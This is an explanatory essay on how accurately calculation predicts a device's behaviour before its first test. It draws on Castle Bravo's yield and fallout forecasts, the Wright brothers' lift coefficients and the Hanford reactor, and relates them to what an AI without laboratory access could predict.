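# How well calculation predicts before the first test: nuclear and aerospace cases, and what they imply for AI without experiments

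## What a prediction before the first test consists of

A pre-test prediction is a forecast of how a device will behave, made before anyone has tested that device or a closely related one. Engineers have had to make such forecasts for bombs, reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, sometimes because a full trial was too expensive or dangerous, and sometimes because someone had to decide whether to build the device. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) quotes the engineer Schwer, who held that people originally built models to predict cases where nobody could or would get experimental data.

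Engineers have long asked what a designer can get right by reasoning and computing, without taking measurements. The question now also applies to AI, because an AI system with a large computer and no laboratory would be in the same position. How far such a system could get with a dangerous technology depends on which parts of a prediction it can work out by reasoning and which require measurement.

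### The parts of a prediction

Suppose nobody has ever built an electric kettle, and a designer wants to predict how long one would take to boil a litre of water that starts at 20°C. The prediction has four parts. The first is input data, the measured quantities that the designer takes as given. For the kettle, these are the heat capacity of water (about 4.19 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by one degree) and the power of the heating element (2,000 watts). The second is a model of the processes, which here is that all the electrical energy goes into the water. The third is the numerical solution. Heating the water by 80 degrees takes 335 kilojoules, and dividing that by 2 kilowatts gives 168 seconds. For a reactor, this step may take weeks of computing on equations that have no exact solution. The fourth is a set of assumptions about the hardware as built, such as that the workshop wound the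 element correctly, the lid fits, and the switch cuts the power when the water boils.

Someone now builds the kettle, and it takes 185 seconds, 17 seconds longer than predicted. The ratio of measured to predicted time is 1.10. This ratio is more useful for comparing unlike devices because it has no units. A perfect prediction has a ratio of 1, and ratios of 2 and one half are equally large misses in opposite directions. With enough earlier measurements, the ratio can also be used to correct predictions. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study by the US National Research Council, gives the example of a model whose results are always 10 percent too low, so its users can adjust them upward. The designer of a first device has no earlier measurements from which to calculate a correction.

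A ratio close to 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two mistakes can cancel. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that agreement with observation can only partly confirm a model, because other models could have produced the same result. They were writing about natural systems such as groundwater, which are messier than most machines, but the same reasoning applies to machines.

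### Why the model cannot reveal its own error

Easterling (2001), in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, wrote the relation between calculation and nature in a form that amounts to this:

measured result = model(inputs) + model error

The equation uses the true inputs, but a designer has only assumed ones, so a forecast can miss because the assumed values are wrong, the model is incomplete, or both. The last term covers everything that affects the real device but is not in the model. For the kettle, this is its 850-gram steel body, which the element has to heat along with the water.

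The designer could try to estimate the error by computing. The element may deliver up to 5 percent more or less than its rating, so the designer simulates a million kettles across that range and finds boiling times between 160 and 177 seconds. That is correct for the model, but the real kettle takes 185 seconds. Another billion runs would not move the range by a second, because every run uses the same model, which omits the kettle's steel. This is why Easterling objects to treating such exercises as a measure of accuracy. They "do not (and cannot)" show the gap between nature and computation. The gap may be negligible, but only a comparison with experiments can establish that.

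*Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025), also from Sandia, shows how badly this can go even with plenty of data. Its example takes 100 noisy measurements generated from a gently curving formula, 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), for x between 0 and 2, and fits a straight line to them, as an analyst unaware of the curve might. The fit gave wrong values with narrow uncertainty, and its 95 percent range failed to contain the data. Beyond x = 2, the line and the curve drift further apart, but the stated uncertainty does not reflect the growing error. If the example is extended to x = 4, the best straight line gives about 7, with error bars of roughly a tenth either way, while the true value is 13.

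Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the expert's argument is sound. What the expert has calculated is the probability of X given A, whereas the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report may put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. No one can fully correct for this, because estimating the chance of a flaw takes a further argument, which might also be flawed.

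But the designer can still reduce the error by thinking about what gets hot besides the water. The heat capacity of steel is in the same handbook as that of water, and including the kettle's steel adds 17 seconds, which brings the prediction to 185 seconds. This model is better, but the designer still cannot calculate how much it leaves out.

A designer who already doubts a particular assumption can include that doubt in the prediction's uncertainty range. Portone and colleagues added a curved term of unknown size and shape to their straight-line model, limited to what seemed physically plausible, and the range widened enough to cover the data. They note that an analyst can set up such a term without any calibration data. The method works only for assumptions that somebody has thought to doubt. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion lowers the chance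 that the conclusion rests on a mistake. For the remaining chance of error, they think the best guide is often the historical record of how frequently theories, models and calculations of the relevant kind have turned out wrong.

### Four sources of error

Analysts usually classify errors by where they arise in the calculation. The National Research Council lists uncertain inputs, differences between the model and reality, too few computer runs, and mistakes in solving or coding the equations. Classifying errors by what the designer lacked is more useful for judging what a designer could do without measuring.

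Missing or wrong input data is the simplest case. A handbook may give a bad value for the heat capacity of steel, or omit the alloy in question. More thought helps only if the right figure already exists somewhere or theory can supply it. Someone checking the calculation may catch a wrong number, but an omitted process is harder to catch because it appears nowhere in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, left out a reaction in this way.

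Sometimes the physics is known but the designer cannot compute it well enough. The equations for moving fluids date from the nineteenth century, but using them to follow every bubble in a boiling kettle would take an impractical amount of computing. Engineers instead use an approximate rule, usually fitted to experiments. A faster computer or a cleverer method helps more directly with this source than with the other three, and an AI might have both.

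Extrapolation means using a model outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it. Water boils at about 90°C at 3,000 metres. A designer whose formula assumes 100°C will predict 168 seconds there, as at sea level, while the same calculation with the right boiling point gives 147. Tests at sea level would never expose the mistake. Designers also can't always tell when they have left the tested range. The National Research Council observes that a complicated device has so many variables that "virtually any new problem will be an extrapolation".

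Tests on the device itself do not necessarily solve this problem. If the designer knows only that the first kettle was 10 percent slow with a full litre, a weak element and a body that soaks up heat explain the result equally well. But for half a litre, the weak element implies about 92 seconds and the heavy body 101. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, attribute much of the difficulty of extrapolation to this kind of ambiguity, and write that existing methods of fitting models to data largely fail at extrapolation. Their own method did predict how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far beyond the data they fitted it to, but they had measurements to start from. In a simpler test, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared several ways of attaching error bars to a fitted model and found none fully reliable outside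 the range of the data.

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) argues that physical models can predict something unobserved because they combine very reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable pieces, such as a rule for how a material stretches or conducts heat. The prediction can go beyond past experience provided that each less reliable piece stays within the range where someone has tested it. For example, conservation of energy holds on a mountain, so if anyone has measured the boiling point of water at low pressure, with any apparatus, a designer can predict how a kettle will behave there without having seen one. Even for an entirely new device, whether the less reliable pieces of its model have been tested in the relevant range matters more than how novel the device looks.

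That leaves interactions between parts and flaws in the built object. Steam from the spout might short a switch that worked on the bench, or a solder joint might be bad. A patient designer could in principle check all 435 pairs among thirty parts for interference, but nothing in the library records the state of a solder joint in a kettle that has not been built. Estimates of overall reliability depend heavily on assumptions at this point. In an example from the National Research Council, a system has fifteen components, each with a failure probability between 0.2 and 0.7 percent, and fails if any one of them does. The system's failure probability is about 3 percent in the best case and 10 percent in the worst. If the analyst assumes that the fifteen probabilities vary independently and evenly within their range, the interval narrows to between 6 and 7 percent, even though nothing new has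 been measured.

### Will it work, how strongly, and what else will it do

A prediction can answer one question well and still be useless for another. The National Research Council insists that any statement of accuracy refer to a specified quantity, because a model may correctly predict the average stress in a part but not the maximum. People generally want to know whether a new device will work, how strong its effect will be, and what else it will do.

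"Will it work?" is often the easiest question to answer, because the answer depends only on whether a result falls on the right side of a threshold. Easterling explains that if the predicted load, plus an allowance for prediction error, is still below the point of failure, the engineer can declare the design sound. This spare capacity is called margin, and it allows even a poor model to predict correctly that a design will work. A kettle with an element twice as powerful as it needs will boil its water even if the prediction was off by 40 percent.

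Expressing the remaining doubt as a single probability of failure leaves out whether units would fail independently or all together. The National Research Council compares a factory in which one unit in ten is faulty with an untested design that has a one in ten chance of resting on wrong science. Any single unit has a 10 percent chance of failing in both cases. If a unit from the factory fails, a spare will probably work, but with the untested design either all of the units work or none do, so building more of them doesn't help.

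Answering "How strongly?" requires a number, so the ratio of measured to predicted value applies here. The kettle's ratio of 1.10 would be close enough for most purposes.

The question "What else will it do?" is open-ended. A kettle, for example, may scald the hand that holds it, blow a fuse, or fill with scale after a month. Often nobody predicted such an effect, so there is no ratio of measured to predicted values to report. This may be the question that matters to an engineer responsible for public safety. Someone who wants only to see a dangerous device work can ignore it, and so needs much less from the calculation.

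### Three meanings of "without testing"

The phrase "without testing" can mean three different things. The mildest is that nobody tries the complete device under the conditions it is meant for, but the designers still test its parts. For a kettle, they would put the heating element in a beaker and hold the switch over steam. A stricter meaning is that the designers run no new experiments of any kind. They have a library and a computer, with handbook values for water and steel and every published measurement of boiling, but they cannot add to these data. Reasoning-only capability is what a designer, human or AI, can get right under this restriction. The strictest meaning is that the designers have no past experimental data either. They would have to derive the heat capacity of water from quantum theory, and the theory's constants, such as the charge of the electron, come from measurement.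 It is therefore doubtful that anyone could design a kettle with no experimental data at all.

Past projects often lacked a full-scale test, but they rarely lacked tests of parts or data from earlier work. Easterling names treaties, regulations and cost as things that prevent tests, and these restrict tests of a complete weapon or aircraft much more than tests of a valve or a metal sample. The National Research Council notes that data on the simplest parts are also the easiest and cheapest to get, which is why engineers start there and work up. A project that can afford to build the device can afford a test bench, so its engineers have had little reason to do without one. Engineers also knew data from earlier work from their years at university.

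The historical cases are therefore indirect evidence about what an AI could predict without a laboratory. When a device worked the first time, the calculation had usually relied on component tests, so the success overstates what reasoning alone would have achieved. Failures are harder to interpret, because the missing fact may have required an experiment that nobody had done, or it may already have been published. Distinguishing the two requires asking, for each failure, whether more thought with the data available at the time would have caught the error.

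## The 1954 Castle tests: a reaction left out of the calculation

In the spring of 1954 the United States tested six thermonuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, in a series called Operation Castle. The first, Castle Bravo, exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March. Its designers at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had forecast a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. Bravo released 15 megatons, the largest yield of any American test. The forecast was too low because lithium-7, which the designers had assumed to be inert, added to the yield.

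The ratio of measured to predicted yield was therefore 2.5. The designers' prediction had been far more accurate 16 months earlier for Ivy Mike, the first American test to get a large amount of energy from fusion. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gives Mike's forecast as 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, a ratio of 1.04. That was a good reason to trust the parts of the calculation that Mike had tested, but it could not reveal an error in a reaction that mattered only to later devices.

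### The point estimate and the upper bound

In the popular version, Bravo's 15-megaton yield was a complete surprise, and the surprise caused the radioactive contamination that followed. *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), the Defense Department's account of radiation exposures in the series, gives a similar explanation. It reports that Bravo significantly exceeded its expected yield and that winds spread the debris over a much larger area than anyone had anticipated.

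Kunkle and Ristvet dispute both parts. The task force that ran the tests had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible. On 18 February, eleven days before the test, the designers sent a figure of about 15 megatons by radiotelegram to Alvin Graves, the scientific director, and William Ogle, who led the scientific group. The designers described this as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and put the most probable yield much lower.

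So the point estimate was too low, and the yield reached the upper bound without exceeding it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, so neither was disinterested, but a dated telegram is better evidence than anyone's later recollection. It is less clear whether the bound was well founded or lucky, because their history does not explain how the designers arrived at it, and at least one senior physicist seems to have had a narrower range in mind. J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had speculated that Bravo might exceed its calculated yield by as much as 20 percent, to about 7 megatons.

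The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. Ogle went further. In December 1953, while still pressing the designers for an official figure, he told planners to position the aircraft for a yield even larger than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. As one would expect when equipment is protected only against the most probable yield, the blast heavily damaged the buildings at Bikini, and the heat started a fire on an island 37 kilometres away.

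### How much the next forecasts improved

Bravo was the first of six tests, so the designers could correct the other forecasts. The table gives the forecasts from the February 1954 schedule, the forecasts revised after Bravo, and the dates and measured yields that Martin and Rowland recorded. The ratio uses the midpoint of any forecast given as a range.

| Test | Date (1954) | Original forecast (megatons) | Revised forecast (megatons) | Measured (megatons) | Measured ÷ original | Measured ÷ revised |
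|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 6.0 | none | 15 | 2.50 | none |
| Romeo | 27 March | 4.0 | 8.0 | 11 | 2.75 | 1.38 |
| Koon | 7 April | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Union | 26 April | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Yankee | 5 May | 8.0 (a different device) | 9.5 | 13.5 | not comparable | 1.42 |
| Nectar | 14 May | 1.8 | 1.0–3.0 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The task force officially released the revised schedule on 14 April, after the Romeo and Koon tests. But its figures for those two look like real forecasts, because someone adjusting them to match the results would probably have changed Koon's 1.5 megatons.

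Bravo's success made the device originally planned for Yankee obsolete, and Graves and Ogle cancelled it although it was already assembled at the test site. Los Alamos hurriedly completed a replacement and flew it out. The original forecast of 8 megatons was therefore for a device that was never fired. The revised figure of 9.5 is probably for the replacement, since it dates from six weeks after Bravo, but it might be an update for the cancelled device. In that case, neither of Yankee's ratios measures how accurate a forecast was.

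The forecasts for Romeo and Union improved a great deal after one surprise. Romeo's original forecast was low by a factor of 2.75 and the revised one by a factor of 1.38. Union's yield was about twice the original forecast but fell well inside the revised range. The top of that range was twice the bottom, while the top of the original range was only a third higher than the bottom, so the designers had raised their estimate and also become less sure of it. But Romeo's yield was still about 40 percent above the revised forecast, and so was Yankee's if the 9.5 figure does describe the replacement. A single total yield shows that a calculation is missing something, but it does not determine how much the missing process will contribute in a different device.

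A cruder method would have been to multiply every forecast by Bravo's ratio of 2.5. That gives 10 megatons for Romeo, which is closer to the actual yield than the designers' revision. But it also gives 8.75 for Union, 4.5 for Nectar and 2.5 for Koon, all worse than the designers' revisions. The designers doubled the Romeo forecast but moved the middle of the Nectar forecast by only about a tenth. This suggests that they had worked out which forecasts depended on the omitted reaction, and that knowing what caused Bravo's error helped them more than knowing how large it was.

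None of this helped with Koon, which came from the newer weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California. Koon failed because of a design flaw unrelated to the error in Bravo's forecast. The designers had raised their yield forecast for Koon by half, but it delivered only 7 percent of the new figure. A concrete structure built to measure the blast received about a tenth of the predicted pressure. Livermore had a second device ready to fire. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, Koon's result made it evident that this device would not work as intended either, so the task force cancelled the test, and that prediction was never checked.

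### Whether thought could have caught the omission

Bravo's forecasters wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would be inert. Checking a calculation tends to miss this kind of omission, but someone could have gone through the materials one by one and asked what evidence there was for treating each as inert. Physicists in 1954 had tables of nuclear masses, from which they could work out whether a given reaction was energetically possible, so they could have questioned the assumption about lithium-7 without a new experiment.

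The masses of the nuclei show whether a reaction can happen but not how often it will, and the nuclear theory of the time could not reliably calculate that. The designers needed a measured reaction rate, which did not require a full-scale test because physicists routinely measured such rates on small samples in a laboratory. The Bravo calculation therefore lacked input data that a component test could have supplied.

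Without that measurement, a careful reasoner could at most have replaced the assumption with a range from no contribution to a large one. That would have widened the forecast without moving its most likely value to 15 megatons. The designers' upper bound already allowed for a yield that large, whatever they based it on. The bound was enough for planning where to put the aircraft, but much less useful to a designer who wanted to know what the device would do.

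### The fallout forecast

Before Mike, scientists met in Chicago to consider whether a very large explosion could trigger an underwater landslide and a tsunami, and an Air Force study examined whether dust from such explosions could cool the Earth. The planners judged both unlikely, and neither happened. Fallout, the radioactive particles that drift down from the cloud, was already a familiar effect, but the 1954 forecast of it failed.

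An explosion at ground level pulverises soil or coral, coats it with radioactive material and lifts it into the air. To predict where it will land, planners need to know where in the cloud the particles start, how fast they fall, and which way the wind blows at each height. For Bravo, the planners assumed that the dangerous particles would start in a column 24 kilometres wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere at about 18 kilometres. They expected particles above that height to stay up. The stratosphere gets warmer with height, so its air does not churn like the air below, and fine dust can hang there for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883. Even at the usual 1.5 kilometres an hour or so, debris from the stratosphere would take more than 12 hours to come down, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

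The Mike test seemed to support this view. It had exploded at ground level on a similar atoll with a yield of the same order, yet monitoring teams could account for only about 5 percent of its debris.

The planners knew they had little data, so they added a safety margin. Kunkle and Ristvet list three changes. The planners counted 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, which doubled the area that ships and aircraft had to avoid. They also widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. Rongelap, one of the two nearest inhabited atolls, lay about 65 kilometres outside the danger zone on the resulting map.

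Within five hours of the Bravo explosion, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the northern islets of Rongelap Atoll, nearly 180 kilometres away. The cloud had climbed to 35 kilometres, and after ten minutes its head was 120 kilometres across. It carried coral grains, some half a millimetre wide or more, that were too heavy to stay suspended in still air and fell from the whole width of the cloud. Kunkle and Ristvet show that extending the borders of the planners' map by about 65 kilometres, to allow for the size of the cloud, brings Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik inside them.

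The added margins, including an upper bound on the yield, could not protect the islanders because they all adjusted numbers within a model that had the debris starting in the wrong place. On the planners' assumption, a higher yield could even look safer for the atolls, because it would put more of the debris into the stratosphere. Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, argued in March 1953 that the rule requiring high-level winds to blow away from inhabited islands could matter less for this reason. The task force kept the rule.

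Scientists at a naval laboratory also made a forecast by taking the fallout measured after a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada in 1951 and scaling it up to the Castle yields. For Bravo's actual yield, that means a factor of more than 13,000. The task force had little confidence in this forecast because Nevada's dry soil and simpler winds were unlike conditions at Bikini. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, later claimed that simple extrapolation from Nevada would have put the inhabited atolls clearly in the fallout area, and that nobody would then have fired Bravo. But Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce the scaled maps from before and after the test, and both show the atolls well clear of danger. The task force had not relied on the small test, but doing so would have given the same wrong answer. A second argument adds little when it leaves out the same thing as the first, and here both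 left out the stratosphere, which the cloud from a 1-kiloton explosion comes nowhere near.

### The yield, the winds and the atolls

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its design yield. They write that the height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend strongly on yield. Union, for example, yielded 6.9 megatons, close to what the designers had expected of Bravo. Its cloud rose to 29 kilometres and was 72 kilometres across after ten minutes, and still growing.

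Their dose figures partly support this. Someone who stayed on Rongelap throughout would have received 180 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from Bravo, 3.4 from Union and 6 from Koon. Koon had less than a fiftieth of Union's yield, but it exploded on land, while Union was on a barge in the lagoon and threw up less solid material. The winds also differed. Yield alone was a poor guide to fallout. Bravo stood on the reef, which added to the contamination, because its many scientific instruments needed solid ground.

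If Bravo's dose had fallen in proportion to its yield, Rongelap would have received about 72 roentgens at 6 megatons, which is 18 times the 3.9-roentgen limit the task force set for its own personnel. However, Union's cloud was 40 percent narrower than Bravo's at the same age. A narrower cloud could have made a large difference to the inhabited islands, because the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider best puts them at the extreme edge of the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet are probably right that some contamination would have occurred, but Union is not evidence that it would have been nearly as severe.

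The winds caused a longer argument. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for the weapons programme, told the press that the wind had not followed the predictions and had shifted south, putting the islands in the path of the fallout. The task force objected within days. Its report found that the winds at the important upper levels had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in the wrong direction but well within the normal error. The difference made things worse, but at Rongelap, 200 kilometres away, 10 degrees amounts to about 35 kilometres, roughly half the shift needed to bring the atoll inside the danger zone predicted by the planners' model.

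Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, told a congressional hearing in 1994 that the wind had not shifted unexpectedly and that the final weather check showed that officials knew there was a problem. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with him about the shift, but call the idea that commanders knowingly exposed the islanders "insulting nonsense". The record of the midnight briefing falls between the two positions. On the most pessimistic reading of the forecast, the combined winds pointed towards Rongelap and Rongerik. The briefers discussed this and decided that the winds were too slow to matter, since fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive. They were right about the slow, low-level winds, which could have carried particles only about 30 kilometres east before the trade winds took them back. But the fallout that reached the atolls came from far above those winds. The commanders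 therefore knew that some of the wind was blowing towards inhabited islands, and they relied on the fallout model's prediction that this was safe.

Technical preparations were complete by 27 February, and the winds on that day or the next were somewhat more favourable, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March.

### The people exposed

Before the Mike test, the task force took the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship as a precaution. It planned to avoid moving anyone for Castle, partly because the small amount of fallout measured from Mike had made the earlier fears look unrealistic, and partly because budgets were tighter.

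As a result, the evacuation began only after the fallout had landed. On the afternoon of the test, a radiation monitor went off scale on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. Commanders doubted the reading because an aircraft they believed to be near the atoll had reported no contamination. The aircraft had changed its search pattern and never gone near Rongerik. Aircraft evacuated the servicemen on 2 March. The task force removed 64 people from Rongelap and 18 from neighbouring Ailinginae on 3 March, and 154 from Utirik on 4 March. The estimated doses were about 130 roentgens for the people on Rongelap, 80 on Ailinginae, 78 on Rongerik and 17 on Utirik. Over the following weeks, many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns, hair loss and changes in their blood. Kunkle and Ristvet, who defend the task force on most points, write that these people, especially the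 children, undoubtedly suffered medically from the fallout.

Counts of the exposed differ mainly in whom they include. Kunkle and Ristvet's total of about 665 island residents matches the numbers above plus 401 people on Ailuk, an atoll south of Utirik, so it also counts the 28 servicemen. The Ailuk figure comes from a 1951 population listing, not a count at the time. A commonly quoted total of 239 Marshallese covers only Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik. The task force did not evacuate Ailuk, although it expected a lifetime dose there of just under 20 roentgens. Later measurements lowered that estimate to 13, still more than three times the limit for the task force's own personnel. Kunkle and Ristvet say that ships were available and that one can argue the decision was wrong.

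Neither total includes people at sea. Martin and Rowland record radiation burns on 37 men aboard two Navy ships, and badge readings of 85 to 95 roentgens for three men from the Bikini boat crews. A Japanese fishing boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru, was about 40 kilometres outside the announced danger area with a crew of 23. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed infection and excessive treatment, but many other accounts describe him as a direct victim of Bravo.

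### Whether thought could have caught the fallout error

Doubts about the fallout were already on record before the test. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from its stratospheric part. In December scientists studying worldwide fallout met and concluded that if Mike's debris had come down, no existing measurement could have detected it. The missing 95 percent could therefore have stayed in the stratosphere or fallen into the open ocean, where nobody was measuring. Anyone who compared these documents before March 1954 could have seen that Mike was weak evidence for the safety of the atolls.

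Choosing between the explanations required new data, which took fairly little effort to collect. Readings from the islands were not enough, because three groups reconstructed Bravo's fallout from very different assumptions and all three matched those readings reasonably well. One placed 80 percent of the radioactivity in the stem of the cloud, while another traced 90 percent of the fallout to the head. Oreskes and colleagues described this difficulty, in which agreement with observation fails to single out one model. After Bravo, oceanographers arranged at short notice to map fallout by sampling seawater, and they used the method on Yankee. The samples were strong evidence against the version with most of the radioactivity in the stem. In 1956, aircraft flying through the clouds of later tests found dose rates in the head five to ten times those in the stem.

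But the planners could have protected the islanders without settling the physics. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, had written in 1953 that with such large explosions no one could ever be sure fallout would miss inhabited islands. Acting on that warning would have meant moving people before the test, as the task force had done at Ujelang, whichever explanation of Mike's missing debris was correct.

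## Wrong or missing data: the Wright brothers' tables and the Hanford reactor

The Bravo forecast lacked one laboratory measurement, the rate of a reaction in lithium-7. Two earlier projects also had wrong or missing data. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright designed a glider using a figure for air pressure that was about 50 percent too high. In 1944 engineers started a reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, without knowing how strongly one of its fission products would absorb neutrons. Both groups reasoned well from the numbers they had. The Wrights recovered by taking measurements, and the Hanford engineers by using spare capacity they had built in before they knew what they would need it for.

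### A glider with a third of the expected lift

Designers around 1900 calculated the lift of a wing with a formula that NASA gives as

L = k × V² × A × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the wind speed in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The coefficient k is the force, in pounds, that a 1-mile-per-hour wind exerts on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it squarely. The last term, c, is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

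The Wrights took k to be 0.005. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*, others had derived this value from a 1759 paper on mills by the English engineer John Smeaton. The brothers took c from a table by Otto Lilienthal, who had made about 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in 1896.

*Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wilbur Wright, 1901), a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, gives enough figures to repeat the forecast. The glider had 308 square feet of wing, and the brothers meant to fly it like a kite in a 17-mile-per-hour wind at an angle of 3 degrees, for which Lilienthal's table gave 0.545. The formula gives a lift of 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or 243 pounds, slightly more than the 240 pounds that the glider and its pilot weighed. But in the trials, that wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put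 the lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds.

The brothers later settled on 0.0033 for k, and NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. With 0.0033, the forecast drops to 160 pounds. The old coefficient had therefore raised the forecast by about half, but even the corrected forecast is twice the actual lift.

### How the brothers found the errors

In the lecture Wilbur listed four possible causes of the shortfall: the wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high, k was at least 20 percent too high, Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 percent too high, and two wings stacked one above the other lifted somewhat less than two separate ones. Correcting for the first three lowers the forecast to about 100 pounds, which explains most of the shortfall. But Wilbur attributed too little of it to k, whose error was much larger than 20 percent, and too much to Lilienthal's table,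 which turned out to be mostly right. Calculated lift is a product of several factors, so measuring a glider's total lift can't show which factor is wrong.

Another comparison was more misleading. Edward Huffaker, who was at the camp, wrote in his *Diary Entry* (Huffaker, 1901) that one measurement gave 240 pounds of lift, while Lilienthal's tables gave 810 and the calculation for a flat surface gave 244. This made curved wings seem hardly better than flat ones, and for a time the Wrights suspected that was true.

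Back in Dayton, they mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode it. The plate faced the wind and had two-thirds of the wing's area. By Lilienthal's table, the two would balance with the wing at 5 degrees, but the wing needed 18. A flat surface in the wing's place needed 24, so curvature did help, and by more than the glider measurements had suggested. Wilbur told Octave Chanute, an engineer who had also built gliders, that this result had led him to recheck the Kitty Hawk calculations, where he traced the discrepancy to k (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 6 October; Wright, 1901). If k is too high, so is the calculated lift of a flat surface, and a real curved wing looks poor by comparison, so the near-perfect match in Huffaker's diary was an accident.

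Wilbur then looked up what others had measured. Samuel Langley, who had published a book of aerodynamic experiments, had found values around 66 percent of Smeaton's, and the US Weather Bureau and an experimenter named Dines had found much the same.

That left c, which the brothers measured in a wind tunnel they built, a box with a fan at one end. Inside it, a balance set a model wing against a flat plate in the same stream of air. Any change in the wind affected both equally, so the balance gave c directly, without k or the wind speed. On 6 October Wilbur had been "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong. Ten days later, with the first tunnel results, he told Chanute that Lilienthal was "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had thought. He added that 0.0033, combined with the tunnel figures for one wing curve, matched the Kitty Hawk observations very well.

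By December the Wrights had tried some 200 shapes and run formal tests on 38, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. Lilienthal's figures were largely correct for his own wings, but the Wrights had extrapolated from them to the 1901 glider, whose wings had a different curve and different proportions. Wilbur got his corrected value of k from the 1901 flight data, according to the Commission's *The Wright Story*. The wind tunnel is often credited with that correction, but its balance could not measure k.

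The slot for the pilot in the 1901 glider's lower wing also reduced the lift, because it made the wing behave like two short, stubby ones. Nobody at the time seems to have suspected this. *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider* (Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues, 2002) reports it from tests of a full-size reproduction in a large wind tunnel at NASA's Langley centre.

Testing shapes in the tunnel was also much faster than building gliders. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* contrasts the 200 shapes the brothers tested that winter with their earlier pace of one glider a year. The 1902 glider confirmed the new tables, and the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides that autumn.

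They then applied the tables to propellers, which they had not measured. They could find no usable theory of propellers, even from marine engineers, so they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued about it for months. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers report that their first propellers, "built entirely from calculation", turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work. This was about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed. The same kind of reasoning had failed in 1901, when the brothers relied on borrowed data, but it worked in 1903 because they had good data.

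### A reactor that stopped and restarted

When a uranium nucleus splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons, and on average at least one of them has to split another nucleus or the reaction dies out. Cooling water, metal tubes and the fragments of split nuclei all absorb neutrons, so designers need a surplus. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and one of its chemists, Dale Babcock, put the entire surplus at about 2 percent (*Dale Babcock's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 1986).

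The physicist John Wheeler was responsible for anticipating problems, and the fission fragments worried him. In *Fission Then and Now*, he recalls that researchers had studied the stable fragments well enough to rule out trouble. Radioactive fragments were harder to rule out. A fragment that decays within hours builds up only until it is disappearing as fast as it forms, so the amount present depends on the reactor's power. The early reactors ran at such low power that even a very strong neutron absorber of this kind would have had no visible effect.

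According to Babcock, Wheeler calculated that the reactor could tolerate an absorber of up to about 150,000 barns. A barn is a unit for how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron. The strongest absorber then known had about 50,000. He and Babcock went to the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to look for signs of a short-lived absorber, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show one. Babcock believed he had the rank to insist on better measurements, but he let the matter drop because he had to go on working with the operators. More than forty years later, he still did not know whether that had been right.

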